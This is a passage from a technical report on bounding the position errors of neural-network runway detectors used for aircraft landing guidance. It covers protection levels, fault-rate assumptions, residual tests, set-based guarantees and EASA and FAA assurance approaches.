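In the runway case, the estimated distance to the runway depends almost entirely on the apparent width of its near end, and a one-pixel change in that width changes the estimate by 2.7 m. If the two corner errors each have σ = 1 pixel, the distance has a standard deviation of 3.8 m. At the risk budget of 10⁻⁵ that Bruvik and colleagues use, the Gaussian limit is 17 m. The table follows because the protection level is proportional to σ.

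| Gross error d | σ if p = 10⁻⁴ | Along-track level | σ if p = 10⁻⁷ | Along-track level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 pixels | 5.4 pixels | 91 m | 3.8 pixels | 65 m |
| 500 pixels | 134 pixels | 2.3 km | 96 pixels | 1.6 km |
| 4,000 pixels (image width) | 1,076 pixels | 18 km | 769 pixels | 13 km |

Even the 65 m protection level exceeds the 40 m horizontal alert limit for LPV, and most of the others exceed the distance to the runway. Making gross errors 1,000 times rarer reduces σ by less than 30%, because σ depends mainly on how large the errors are. At p = 10⁻⁷ the designer would do better to leave gross errors uncovered and count their probability against the risk budget, as core–tail overbounding allows, but at p = 10⁻⁴ they are too common for that.

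Cropping the image around the runway, as Valentin and colleagues do, lowers the largest possible error, provided the crop contains the right runway. The runway in this example is about 830 pixels tall, so a crop that contains all of it still permits errors of several hundred pixels.

The levels in the table assume independent errors with symmetric, single-peaked distributions. For errors of unknown shape, the wide-sense method would raise the levels by as much as a third, from 91 m to about 120 m. The rate p must also hold in every credible condition. If the network misplaced a corner by 500 pixels in one foggy image out of ten, σ would have to be 390 pixels. A σ this large would make the residual test useless, because a corner could be hundreds of pixels off and still fit the error model.

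### A narrow Gaussian with separate faults

Bruvik and colleagues keep σ at 1 pixel and treat gross errors as faults, which the residual test has to catch. Their protection level allows for the largest fault that the test might miss. The algorithm works as follows, with figures calculated here for the four-corner runway case:

1. Linearise PnP at the estimated pose, and divide each coordinate by its σ so that every nominal error has a standard deviation of 1.
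2. Set the threshold of the residual test from the permitted rate of false alarms. Eight coordinates and six unknowns leave two degrees of freedom, and a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ then gives a threshold of 4.8 for the length of the residual.
3. List the faults to monitor and assign each a probability. With four corners, the test can only monitor faults in a single corner, because two good corners would provide just four coordinates for six unknowns. Each corner gets a fault probability of 10⁻⁴.
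4. Subtract the probability of all unmonitored faults from the integrity budget of 10⁻⁵. Give half of the remainder to nominal errors and half to monitored faults.
5. Calculate the nominal part of the level. Here K is 4.57, which gives about 18 m.
6. Calculate how often the test may miss a fault. Single-corner faults have a total probability of 4×10⁻⁴ and a budget of 5×10⁻⁶, so the test may miss one in 80. It misses a fault that often if the fault alone would produce a residual of length 7.0.
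7. For each possible fault, find the direction that moves the position furthest per unit of residual. The worst case is 61 m per unit.
8. Add the two parts: 61 × 7.0 + 18 ≈ 445 m.

This agrees with the level of over 400 m that Bruvik and colleagues report. Nearly all of it comes from the possible fault, in which one near corner is about 160 pixels too far to the side. The near end then looks 160 pixels too wide or too narrow, which makes the distance wrong by about 430 m. The mistake is detectable only from the width of the far end, where one pixel corresponds to 44 m of distance, so the discrepancy is only 10 pixels, shared between two corners. The vertical coordinates do not help, because PnP can fit them with a height error of 80 m and a pitch error of 0.9°.

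Errors this large also make the linear approximation less accurate. If the displaced corner makes the runway look wider and the software places the aircraft 385 m too close, the level it computes at that position is only about 360 m.

More keypoints reduce the level sharply, because a displaced corner no longer fits the other points along the same edge. The along-track level falls to about 32 m with 20 keypoints and to below 26 m with 30. The nominal part of the level shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) and the fault part to n^(−3/4), where n is the number of keypoints.

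Knowing the aircraft's attitude also tightens the bounds, because an error in pitch can no longer offset an error in distance. At 2 km from the runway with four corners, the along-track level drops from over 700 m to under 140 m. The cross-track and height levels, which were between 24 and 52 m, drop to about 2.5 m and 6 m. These figures are for an exactly known attitude, so they don't account for pitch error, which would shift all the keypoints together.

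With 20 keypoints, the protection level is below LPV's horizontal alert limit, but the risk budget of 10⁻⁵ is 50 times looser than the 2×10⁻⁷ per approach that ICAO allows for satellite-guided approaches such as LPV. If the algorithm's assumptions hold, tightening the budget to 10⁻⁷ would raise the level for four corners only from 445 m to about 550 m. However, those assumptions are much harder to justify at that probability.

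### Fault rates that nobody has measured

Bruvik and colleagues assume the Gaussian noise and the fault rate of 10⁻⁴ per keypoint. They say operational use would require bounding the deployed detector's fault rate and checking its predicted σ, and leave both to future work.

The protection level gives little indication that the assumed fault rate is too low. With four corners, a true rate of 10⁻³ would require a level of about 510 m instead of 445 m. But at 1.3×10⁻³ no finite level would suffice, because simultaneous faults in two corners, which the test cannot monitor, would use up the whole budget.

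Existing data do not show which side of that line a real detector is on. Fritsch and colleagues tested a corner detector that failed on about one in twelve suitable images, but that count combines misplaced corners with unreported ones. The fault rate would be 10⁻⁴ per corner only if about one in 200 of those failures was a misplaced corner.

The assumption that faults are independent matters even more. Four corners form six pairs, so if each corner has a fault rate of 10⁻⁴ and faults are independent, the probability of two simultaneous faults is 6 × (10⁻⁴)² = 6×10⁻⁸, which is negligible in a budget of 10⁻⁵. But a single cause may displace both corners at one end, such as a painted line that the network mistakes for the end of the pavement. If 1% of each corner's faults have such a shared cause, each end has a double fault with probability 10⁻⁶, and the total for both ends is 2×10⁻⁶, over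 30 times the figure for independent faults. If the share is 5%, double faults use up the entire budget and the protection level is infinite. With a budget of 10⁻⁷, a share of one fault in 5,000 has the same effect.

| Share of each corner's faults with a shared cause | Probability of a double fault | Part of the 10⁻⁵ budget used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6×10⁻⁸ | 0.6% |
| 1% | 2×10⁻⁶ | About 20% |
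| 5% | 10⁻⁵ | All of it |

Testing can establish the single-fault rate more easily than the double-fault rate. About 30,000 independent images without a fault in a given corner would show, with 95% confidence, that the corner's fault rate is below 10⁻⁴. Showing directly that the double-fault rate is below 6×10⁻⁸ would take 50 million images without a double fault, so that bound relies instead on the assumption that faults in different corners are independent.

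With at least five keypoints, the algorithm can also monitor pairs of faults, and Bruvik and colleagues find that the resulting increase in the protection level shrinks as keypoints are added. But a shared cause may displace many keypoints at once. If the network follows a taxiway instead of the runway's left edge, every keypoint on that edge is wrong. The keypoints on the right edge cannot fix the pose by themselves, because they lie on one straight line and would appear in exactly the same places in the image if the camera were rotated around that line. The worst-case calculation for a faulty edge therefore gives no finite protection level, however many keypoints there are. Known attitude would remove this ambiguity, but it would not reveal that the network had mistaken a parallel runway of the same size for the correct one, because all the keypoints would be consistent with one another.

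Satellite fault rates, by contrast, come from historical monitoring data. Ground stations observe each satellite continuously, so engineers can count faults such as the clock jump and the wrong orbit described earlier, then divide by the hours of operation. Advanced RAIM also assigns a separate probability to faults that affect a whole constellation. A camera designer could likewise assign probabilities to faults that affect a whole edge or a whole runway, since the algorithm accepts any list of faults and probabilities. But someone would have to measure those probabilities, and retraining the network could change them.

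### Mixtures and lists of candidates

A mixture of Gaussians can describe both precise ordinary errors and rare gross ones. Suppose the horizontal error of each near corner has σ = 1 pixel, except that with a probability of 10⁻⁴ it has σ = 200 pixels. At a risk of 10⁻⁵, a single Gaussian with σ = 200 pixels gives an along-track level of 3.4 km, and the mixture reduces this to about 1.1 km. The level can't go much lower without a fault test, because one of the two corners has a gross error in one image out of 5,000. That is 20 times the permitted risk, so any valid bound must extend into the range of the gross errors.

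*Data-driven protection levels for camera and 3D map-based safe urban localization* (Gupta and Gao, 2021) uses Gaussian mixtures to compute protection levels for cars in cities. A network compares a camera image with a view of a laser-scanned 3D map, rendered from the car's estimated position, and predicts the error in that position. To gauge the uncertainty of this prediction, the method repeats it for 24 other positions within 1 m along each axis and 5° of the estimate. Because the offsets are known, each run gives another prediction of the original error. Each prediction becomes one Gaussian in the mixture, with a σ from a second network. The protection level is the distance that the error has a 1% probability of exceeding under this mixture.

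Gupta and Gao tested the method on a drive in Karlsruhe that they had not used for training. When the protection levels were based only on the second network's σ, the lateral and longitudinal errors exceeded them 5% of the time. With the mixture, the errors exceeded them about 1% of the time, as intended. When the lateral level was valid and below the alarm limit, it exceeded the actual error by only 0.49 m on average. However, the false-alarm rate, by the study's weighted measure, was 47% for lateral levels and 40% for longitudinal ones.

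When the risk was set below 1%, the method either failed to reduce the failure rate correspondingly or greatly increased the protection levels and false alarms. Gupta and Gao suggest that their mixture may not represent the uncertainty accurately at those probabilities. One reason could be that all 24 predictions come from the same network, so if they agree on a wrong answer, the mixture is narrow. The method also gives less weight to predictions that disagree with the rest. A prediction at ten times the typical distance from the median gets about 1/850 of the weight of one at the median. This tightens the protection level at a 1% risk, but at 10⁻⁷ the correct level could depend on the discounted prediction.

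Later work has made mixtures easier to use safely once a designer has one. The sum of eight errors with three components each has up to 6,561 components, and merging them carelessly can make the tail too light. *Safe Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Reduction for Linear Error Propagation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces any mixture of zero-mean Gaussians with a two-component mixture. The method keeps the largest σ, then chooses the smaller σ and the weights so that the new tail has the same probability and slope as the old one at the protection level. The paper proves that the new tail is at least as heavy at every distance. DeCleene's theorem then allows the receiver to repeat the reduction each time it adds an independent error.

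For the two near corners, the exact mixture has three components, with σ of 1.4 pixels for no gross error, 200 for one and 283 for two. The reduction keeps the widest component and replaces the other two with a single component of about 80 pixels. This is much too wide for ordinary errors, but it leaves the protection level unchanged. Adding further errors can then raise the level above the exact one. In tests with twelve errors, the method took 8.7 milliseconds instead of 167. All the tests used synthetic mixtures, and the proof assumes the original mixture is correct. For a runway detector, the designer would still have to justify the 10⁻⁴ and the 200 pixels.

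Sometimes the software can list the possible mistakes. The US patent application *Vision-Based Navigation System Incorporating High-Confidence Error Overbounding of Multiple Optical Poses* (2023) gives the example of a camera that sees three bars from a longer row of approach lights. They could be bars one to three or bars two to four, and the two resulting positions can be over 60 m apart. The proposed system calculates a pose and an overbound for each candidate. It discards a candidate only if it is improbable enough compared with the permitted integrity failure rate, for instance because it contradicts the inertial sensor data. It then computes one limit that covers all the remaining candidates.

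If the candidates' probabilities are known, the system uses them to weight the candidates' error probabilities. If not, it treats whichever candidate gives the widest limit as certain to be correct. For two positions 60 m apart, each with a protection level of 20 m, the combined range is 100 m long, or 50 m either side of its midpoint. This handles a two-peaked error even when the probability of each peak is unknown. But the correct candidate has to be on the list, and a network that reports only one position for each corner provides no alternatives.

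### Sets of possible poses

A designer can also avoid error distributions altogether by proving that the true pose lies within a certain set. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, do this for black-and-white images from an event camera, which records changes in brightness. The camera's geometry and the runway's dimensions determine which pixels the runway would occupy from any given position. They divide the possible aircraft states into small regions and calculate, for each one, every pixel that the runway could cover. The software then works as follows:

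1. Erase everything in the image outside the pixels that belong to one region.
2. Check whether the remaining lines could be the runway as seen from that region.
3. Repeat this for all the regions, and select the one that matches.
4. Accept an ordinary neural network's estimate if it lies in the selected region. Otherwise, use the centre of the region.

The theorem limits the error to 4Lδ, where δ is the size of a region in image coordinates and L is the largest change in the aircraft's state per unit of change in the image. The error cannot exceed this limit, whatever the neural network does, provided that nothing else in the image looks like a runway and no noise falls on the pixels where the runway could appear from the correct region. A second runway violates the first condition, and a vehicle on the runway could violate the second.

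The experiment used a model runway 0.3 m long, with pitch as the only angle and the sideways position fixed. The camera recorded 1,320 images, and the paper reports errors for two of them, both within the bound. Preparing 27 regions took nine hours on a laptop. A full pose has six dimensions, and dividing each into ten steps would give a million regions. Preparing them at the same speed would take 38 years, although many computers could share the work.

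Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, extend the guarantee to all six dimensions and to the neural network itself. They generate ideal images of a flat object of known shape on a grid of poses, run the network on each, and record its largest error ε. Between grid points, the error can grow only as fast as the image changes with the pose and the network's output changes with the image. For an image with some noise, the bound is

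error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + L₂n + ε.

Here δ is how far apart two poses can be and still produce the same image, and η is the grid spacing. L₁ is the greatest rate at which the image changes with the pose, L₂ is the greatest rate at which the network's output changes with the image, and n is the permitted amount of pixel noise. A network with a large L₂ has a loose bound. A finer grid tightens the bound, but halving the spacing in six dimensions requires 64 times as many test images.

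The noise doesn't have to be random or independent. All the wrong pixels can lie along one edge of the object, as long as there are not too many. This removes the problem of keypoints that move together. The bound applies only to black-and-white images in which the whole object is visible, from poses within a fixed region. Santa Cruz and colleagues state that it does not cover a large obstruction or an overall change in lighting. Their experiments with a real camera used a traffic sign, and they propose runway markings as one application.

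An ordinary colour camera would need another step to turn its picture into a black-and-white outline of the runway. If a neural network did this, the designer would again have to bound a neural network's errors, to show that they stay within the noise limit n. Methods that verify a network's response to small changes in an image face the same difficulty, because their proofs cover only the changes that the designer has described mathematically, and fog is much harder to describe than a camera movement. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) calculates guaranteed ranges for pixel values as the camera moves, and applies them to a network that classifies runway images. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies keypoint detectors for all keypoints jointly.

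The conformal sets of Yang and Pavone need no model of the image, but they guarantee only an average success rate over images like those used for calibration. Guaranteeing a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ would take about ten million calibration images.

A set-based bound can still contribute to a protection level if its conditions fail rarely enough, or if the software detects the failures. The 2026 method partly checks the conditions by comparing the camera's image with the ideal images for poses near the estimate, and it reports no runway if none is close enough. An image taken in thick fog would probably fail this check and make the system unavailable, which is safe. But with noisy images, a match proves that the runway is there only if nothing else could produce a similar outline. The designer would therefore need to know how often an image breaks the conditions and still passes the check, which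 is another fault rate that nobody has measured.

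## What happens to the integrity argument when no bound holds?

A protection level is the conclusion of an argument. For a camera that locates runway corners, the argument has five steps:

1. In every credible condition, a Gaussian with the predicted σ overbounds the nominal pixel errors.
2. The bound still holds after PnP turns the pixel errors into a position error.
3. Any error that the Gaussian does not cover is a fault on a known list, and no fault is more frequent than assumed.
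4. The residual test misses each listed fault no more often than calculated.
5. The position error therefore exceeds the protection level without an alarm no more often than the risk budget allows.

Bruvik and colleagues write the conclusion as a sum. In slightly simpler notation, it is

P₀ · P(|e| > PL | no fault) + Σ Pᵢ · P(|e| > PL and no alarm | fault i) + P_rest ≤ I.

Here e is the position error, P₀ is the probability of no fault, Pᵢ is the probability of fault i, P_rest is the probability of fault combinations that the test does not monitor, and I is the budget.

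Without an overbound, the first term has no known upper limit. The other terms are affected too. An error outside the Gaussian model counts as a fault, so an uncovered tail raises the fault rates, which nobody has measured for a neural network. The alarm threshold and miss rates are also calculated from the same Gaussian.

### How much risk a Gaussian can hide

Suppose the position error follows a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, but the software assumes a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and K = 5.33. The protection level is then 6.88 times the scale of the Student-t distribution. For 5 degrees of freedom, the probability of an error beyond t, in either direction, is

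1 − (2/π) · [θ + sin θ · (cos θ + ⅔cos³θ)], where θ = arctan(t/√5).

At t = 6.88 this is 9.9×10⁻⁴. The software reports a risk of 10⁻⁷ and the real one is about 10⁻³, or 10,000 times as high. Lighter tails do less damage:

| Real error distribution | Risk of exceeding the protection level | Multiple of the intended risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Student-t, 30 degrees of freedom | 5.4×10⁻⁶ | 54 |
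| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 1.4×10⁻⁴ | 1,400 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9.9×10⁻⁴ | 9,900 |

Nobody knows which row best matches a runway detector's errors. The error with 30 degrees of freedom would look Gaussian on almost any calibration plot, yet its risk is 54 times the budget. Adding errors together reduces the risk only a little. If the position error is the sum of four independent, equally large errors with 5 degrees of freedom, the risk is still 2.4×10⁻⁴.

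An error beyond the protection level is dangerous only if it also exceeds the alert limit, so the gap between the two can provide a margin. If the protection level is half the alert limit, the error with 5 degrees of freedom exceeds the alert limit with a probability of about 4×10⁻⁵. Reducing this probability to 10⁻⁷ would require keeping the protection level below 15% of the alert limit, or below 6 m for LPV's horizontal alert limit of 40 m.

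### What the residual test can still catch

The residual test compares the corners with one another, so one might expect it to notice when the error model is wrong. With four corners, the squared length of the residual, in units of the predicted σ, should follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. This distribution exceeds x with probability exp(−x/2). If the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ and the real errors are s times as large as predicted, the false-alarm rate becomes

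(10⁻⁵)^(1/s²).

The table assumes Gaussian errors and one independent test a second during a 150-second approach.

| Real σ divided by predicted σ | False alarms per test | Approaches with a false alarm | Risk of exceeding the protection level at K = 5.33 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.15% | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.2 | 3.4×10⁻⁴ | 5% | 9×10⁻⁶ |
| 1.5 | 0.6% | 59% | 4×10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 5.6% | Nearly all | 0.8% |

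A σ that is too small therefore causes many false alarms, which Valentin and colleagues warn could make the system unusable. When the errors are Gaussian and the weights are in the right proportion, the residual and the position error are statistically independent, so the alarms do not make the remaining positions safer. In the last row, 94% of the images pass the test, and the position error exceeds the protection level in 0.8% of those too.

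If σ is too large, faults become harder to detect. When the predicted σ is twice the real one, a corner has to be displaced twice as far to trigger an alarm. The camera's protection level also doubles, so it still covers the undetected fault, but availability falls. A system that uses the residual test without a protection level, such as the 2025 design by Valentin and colleagues, has nothing to compensate for the lost sensitivity. They prefer slight underconfidence for safety, saying it keeps the test sensitive to failures, but in the test they describe, a larger σ reduces sensitivity.

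With four corners, pixel error has eight independent directions, and near the solution, errors along six of them change the estimated pose without leaving any residual. Valentin and colleagues note that if the errors at all the corners are perfectly correlated, the corners can fit a wrong pose perfectly. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* warns that PnP can also return a wrong pose whose residuals are nearly as small as those of the right one.

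The test does catch some gross errors. Valentin and colleagues took their network's predictions for the validation images and moved the far end of the runway by 184 m, to imitate a mistake the network had made. The resulting residuals were clearly separate from the normal ones, because no pose of the aircraft fits a runway of the wrong length. This is good evidence that the test can catch that particular mistake, but even if it did so in all 1,261 images, we could only conclude that its miss rate is below about one in 420.

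Adding checks does not always reduce the risk. In an example from *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, 60% of the measurements share the same large error, so a check that rejects the minority discards the correct measurements.

### Moving the risk or relying less on the camera

A designer can have the Gaussian cover less of the distribution and count all errors outside that part as faults. The next table shows this for eight pixel coordinates with Student-t errors (5 degrees of freedom), with a total risk of 10⁻⁷ allowed for undetected faults.

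| σ, in multiples of the real standard deviation | Probability of a fault in at least one coordinate, at most | Faults the monitor may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1.6% | 1 in 160,000 |
| 2.8 | 1.6×10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,600 |
| 5.9 | 1.6×10⁻⁶ | 1 in 16 |

A small σ requires an extremely reliable monitor, while a large one makes the protection level wide and the residual test insensitive. The table is also based on a known tail. For a real detector, the designer would have to measure the values in the middle column.

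Another response is to use the system only where a person can check its output. AIN's *EASA Addresses AI Implementation Updated Concept Paper* (2024) describes a visual landing system from the company Daedalean, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses as an example in its guidance. The system guides a pilot landing on hard-surface runways by day in good visibility, and attaches an uncertainty and a validity flag to its output. In those conditions the pilot can see the runway and notice a gross error. But the system offers no guidance in cloud or at night, when satellite landing systems are most useful.

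A camera can also be used to check another source. Suppose satellite guidance has an undetected dangerous error on one approach in 100,000, and the crew abandons the approach whenever the camera and the satellites disagree by more than a set distance. If this check misses at most 1 in 100 such errors, the combined risk is at most 10⁻⁷. Showing a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent approaches without a miss, whereas showing a risk of 10⁻⁷ directly would take about 30 million. A designer could create the test cases by adding artificial satellite errors to recorded approaches. The shape of the tail also matters much less at 1%, where the limit for a Student-t error with 5 degrees of freedom is only 21% larger than the Gaussian one.

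The cross-check works only if the two sources fail independently, and every false disagreement causes an abandoned approach. It also gives no guidance when the satellite signal is lost.

Blending the camera and satellite positions in one filter is riskier. Klushyn and colleagues describe the camera position as an independent measurement source for such a filter, which is true in the sense that it needs no radio signals. But suppose the satellite position has a σ of 2 m, and the camera position has a real σ of 6 m and a stated σ of 1 m. The filter gives the camera 80% of the weight. The blended position has a real σ of 4.8 m, which is worse than the satellites alone, while the filter reports 0.9 m. Its protection level at K = 5.33 is 4.8 m, and the error exceeds it about a third of the time. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* cites road tests in which blending camera and satellite data sometimes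 gave larger errors than satellites alone, probably because the camera's error model was wrong.

### Two separate navigation solutions

*Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, by Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, describes a design for Category I approaches where jamming may interrupt the satellite signal. The aircraft computes two positions in parallel and doesn't blend satellite and camera measurements. The main position uses satellites with SBAS corrections, an inertial sensor and a barometric altimeter. The second uses a camera in place of the satellites. The aircraft follows the main position until the system declares satellite service lost, then switches to the second.

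The design mainly improves continuity, the ability to complete an approach without losing guidance. The requirement covers the last 15 seconds, and Thys and colleagues derive it from an accident rate:

- The target is at most one lost aircraft in 100 million approaches. They assume ten dangerous incidents for each accident, so the limit for incidents is 10⁻⁷.
- Half of this goes to integrity and half to continuity.
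- The crew can often recover, especially when guidance simply stops. Dividing out the crew's help, by a factor of 7 for integrity and 2,000 for continuity, gives limits of 3.5×10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ per approach.
- Causes outside the aircraft's own equipment, such as satellite faults, jamming or fog, may use 2×10⁻⁷ and 8×10⁻⁵ of these.

With both a satellite and a camera solution, the aircraft loses guidance only if both fail. Thys and colleagues assume that weather blinds the camera on 5% of approaches and allow another 3% for false alarms, so the camera is unavailable on 8%. The satellite signal may then fail on one approach in 1,000, which is 12.5 times as often as without a camera, and both will fail on 10⁻³ × 0.08 = 8×10⁻⁵ of approaches. The multiplication assumes that satellite outages and bad visibility are unrelated, which is reasonable for jamming.

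Each solution gets the full integrity budget of 2×10⁻⁷, because nobody knows in advance which one the aircraft will use. The satellite solution keeps its existing safety argument, and the camera adds no new faults to it. Thys and colleagues allocate 4×10⁻⁸ of the camera's budget to nominal errors and the rest to faults. Their article gives the fault share as 1.6×10⁻⁸, but it must be 1.6×10⁻⁷ for the two shares to add up to the total. They assume a fault occurs on 1.6 approaches in 10,000, so the monitor can miss at most one fault in 1,000 with the corrected figure, or one in 10,000 with the printed one.

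The camera therefore still needs a bound whenever it is in use. The nominal share of 4×10⁻⁸ assumes the noise is Gaussian out to about 5.5σ, and the fault rate is slightly more cautious than a value suggested in an earlier paper. If satellite service failed on one approach in 1,000 and the camera's real risk were 10⁻³, the camera would add 10⁻⁶ to the average risk, five times the budget. Thys and colleagues don't rely on outages being rare. Under specific risk, a designer could not rely on that either, because the system declares the outage before it switches to the camera.

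Neural networks also make it harder to separate equipment failures from environmental errors, as this budget requires. The manufacturer has to show that equipment failures are rare enough, and the navigation monitor handles errors caused by the scene. Thys and colleagues assume that a measurement is correct if no equipment has failed. This assumption does not hold when a network marks a taxiway as the runway edge, because no equipment has failed and the scene may be ordinary. Their article lists feature detection errors under equipment and the detection of a wrong runway under the environment. A designer would have to assign each kind of network error explicitly to one of these categories, because otherwise the manufacturer's analysis and the monitor might both omit it.

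### What regulators ask for

EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI. The draft adds advanced automation, in which a human may be absent during the operation, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

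In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) set out the evidence it expects. An applicant has to define what the system is for and where it may operate, show that the training data are representative, test performance and robustness, monitor the system in service, and link all this to the aircraft's safety assessment. EASA does not mention error overbounds in the paper, either as a requirement or as an accepted method for a learned component, but it does say that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

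Designers still need an overbound even if no rule mentions one. ICAO also set only the integrity risk for satellite systems and left the bounding method to the designer. If a camera is to guide a Category I approach, its designer still has to justify a risk figure such as 2×10⁻⁷, in addition to meeting any AI rules.

According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), current EASA guidance requires applicants to show complete coverage of the conditions in which the system may operate. This partly addresses the problem of changing conditions, because it ensures that every permitted condition is tested, but it does not establish how often large errors occur in each one. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ in each of the 800 combinations of conditions in the earlier example would take a total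 of 24 billion independent samples without a failure.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the forthcoming ED-324, from the European standards body EUROCAE, as the first dedicated aviation standard for AI and gives December 2026 as its target date.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a study of a different kind of safety argument. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. "DAL A" is the strictest level of design assurance, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The report states that it is not FAA policy.

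The study's system has three cameras, each with its own neural network and a filter for unusual images. This protects well against a dirty lens but less well against mistakes that the networks share. If each network were wrong once in 1,000 times, independently, two would be wrong together about three times in a million. If 1% of each network's errors were shared by all three, those shared errors alone would occur ten times in a million. Darkness is a plausible shared cause. The study's network, trained on simulated images from all conditions, had a mean squared error four to six times as large at night as in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud.

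### Other kinds of assurance argument

Paul and colleagues base their case on the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to approve software that existing standards do not suit. The three properties require that the developers have defined the right behaviour (intent), that the product behaves that way in foreseeable conditions (correctness), and that anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). A structured argument connects each property to evidence, such as test results, training data and an analysis of how the network's errors would affect the aircraft.

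This approach covers hazards that an overbound does not, including the loss of all output and the way other equipment uses a wrong output. It also fits the evidence that no single method is enough. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods for machine learning, which found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural limits each meet only some of the objectives.

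A second approach is to examine the network's internal signals. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) argue that tests alone cannot show whether a network has learned what a runway looks like or depends on accidental features of the images. They trained a runway detector on images from two flight simulators and two satellite image services, then broke its internal signals into combinations of 512 patterns. They called a pattern "contentful" if it appeared about equally often in all four image sources and "stylistic" if it appeared mainly in some of them. Contentful patterns, which included runway edges and threshold markings, accounted for 82% of the weight in the detector's output.

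They also built a monitor that checks whether an image contains enough of the useful patterns. Using only 34 patterns, it scored a randomly chosen image with a runway higher than a randomly chosen image without one 96% of the time. It could therefore reject some images that lack these patterns, even when the network outputs a small σ.

These results do not bound the error. A second version of the detector, trained from scratch, gave contentful patterns almost the same weight (80%), but its mean error was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4. The better version's median error was 1.9 pixels, and the gap between that and its mean of 4.4 suggests a long tail of errors from hidden or partly visible runways. The monitor's test used images with no runway corners, which should be easier to recognise than a runway with one misplaced corner. Its ranking was right 96% of the time, which is far short of what is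 needed from a monitor that may miss only one fault in 1,000.

Defenders of these approaches can answer that aviation already accepts ordinary software without a measured failure rate. Instead, developers must follow a strict process, which is stricter for more critical functions. If that is enough for an autopilot, a similar process might be enough for a neural network.

The comparison holds for the code that runs the network, but not for the accuracy of its measurements. A satellite receiver's software is also built to a strict process, which gives confidence that the receiver calculates the protection level correctly from σ. The evidence that σ is large enough comes from years of measured signal errors. A learned detector supplies both the measurement and its σ, so it also needs evidence from measured errors that its σ is large enough. Process arguments and internal inspection can provide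 more of the evidence in a cross-check, where the camera has to be right 99% of the time, than in the second solution of Thys and colleagues, where the aircraft depends on the camera alone.
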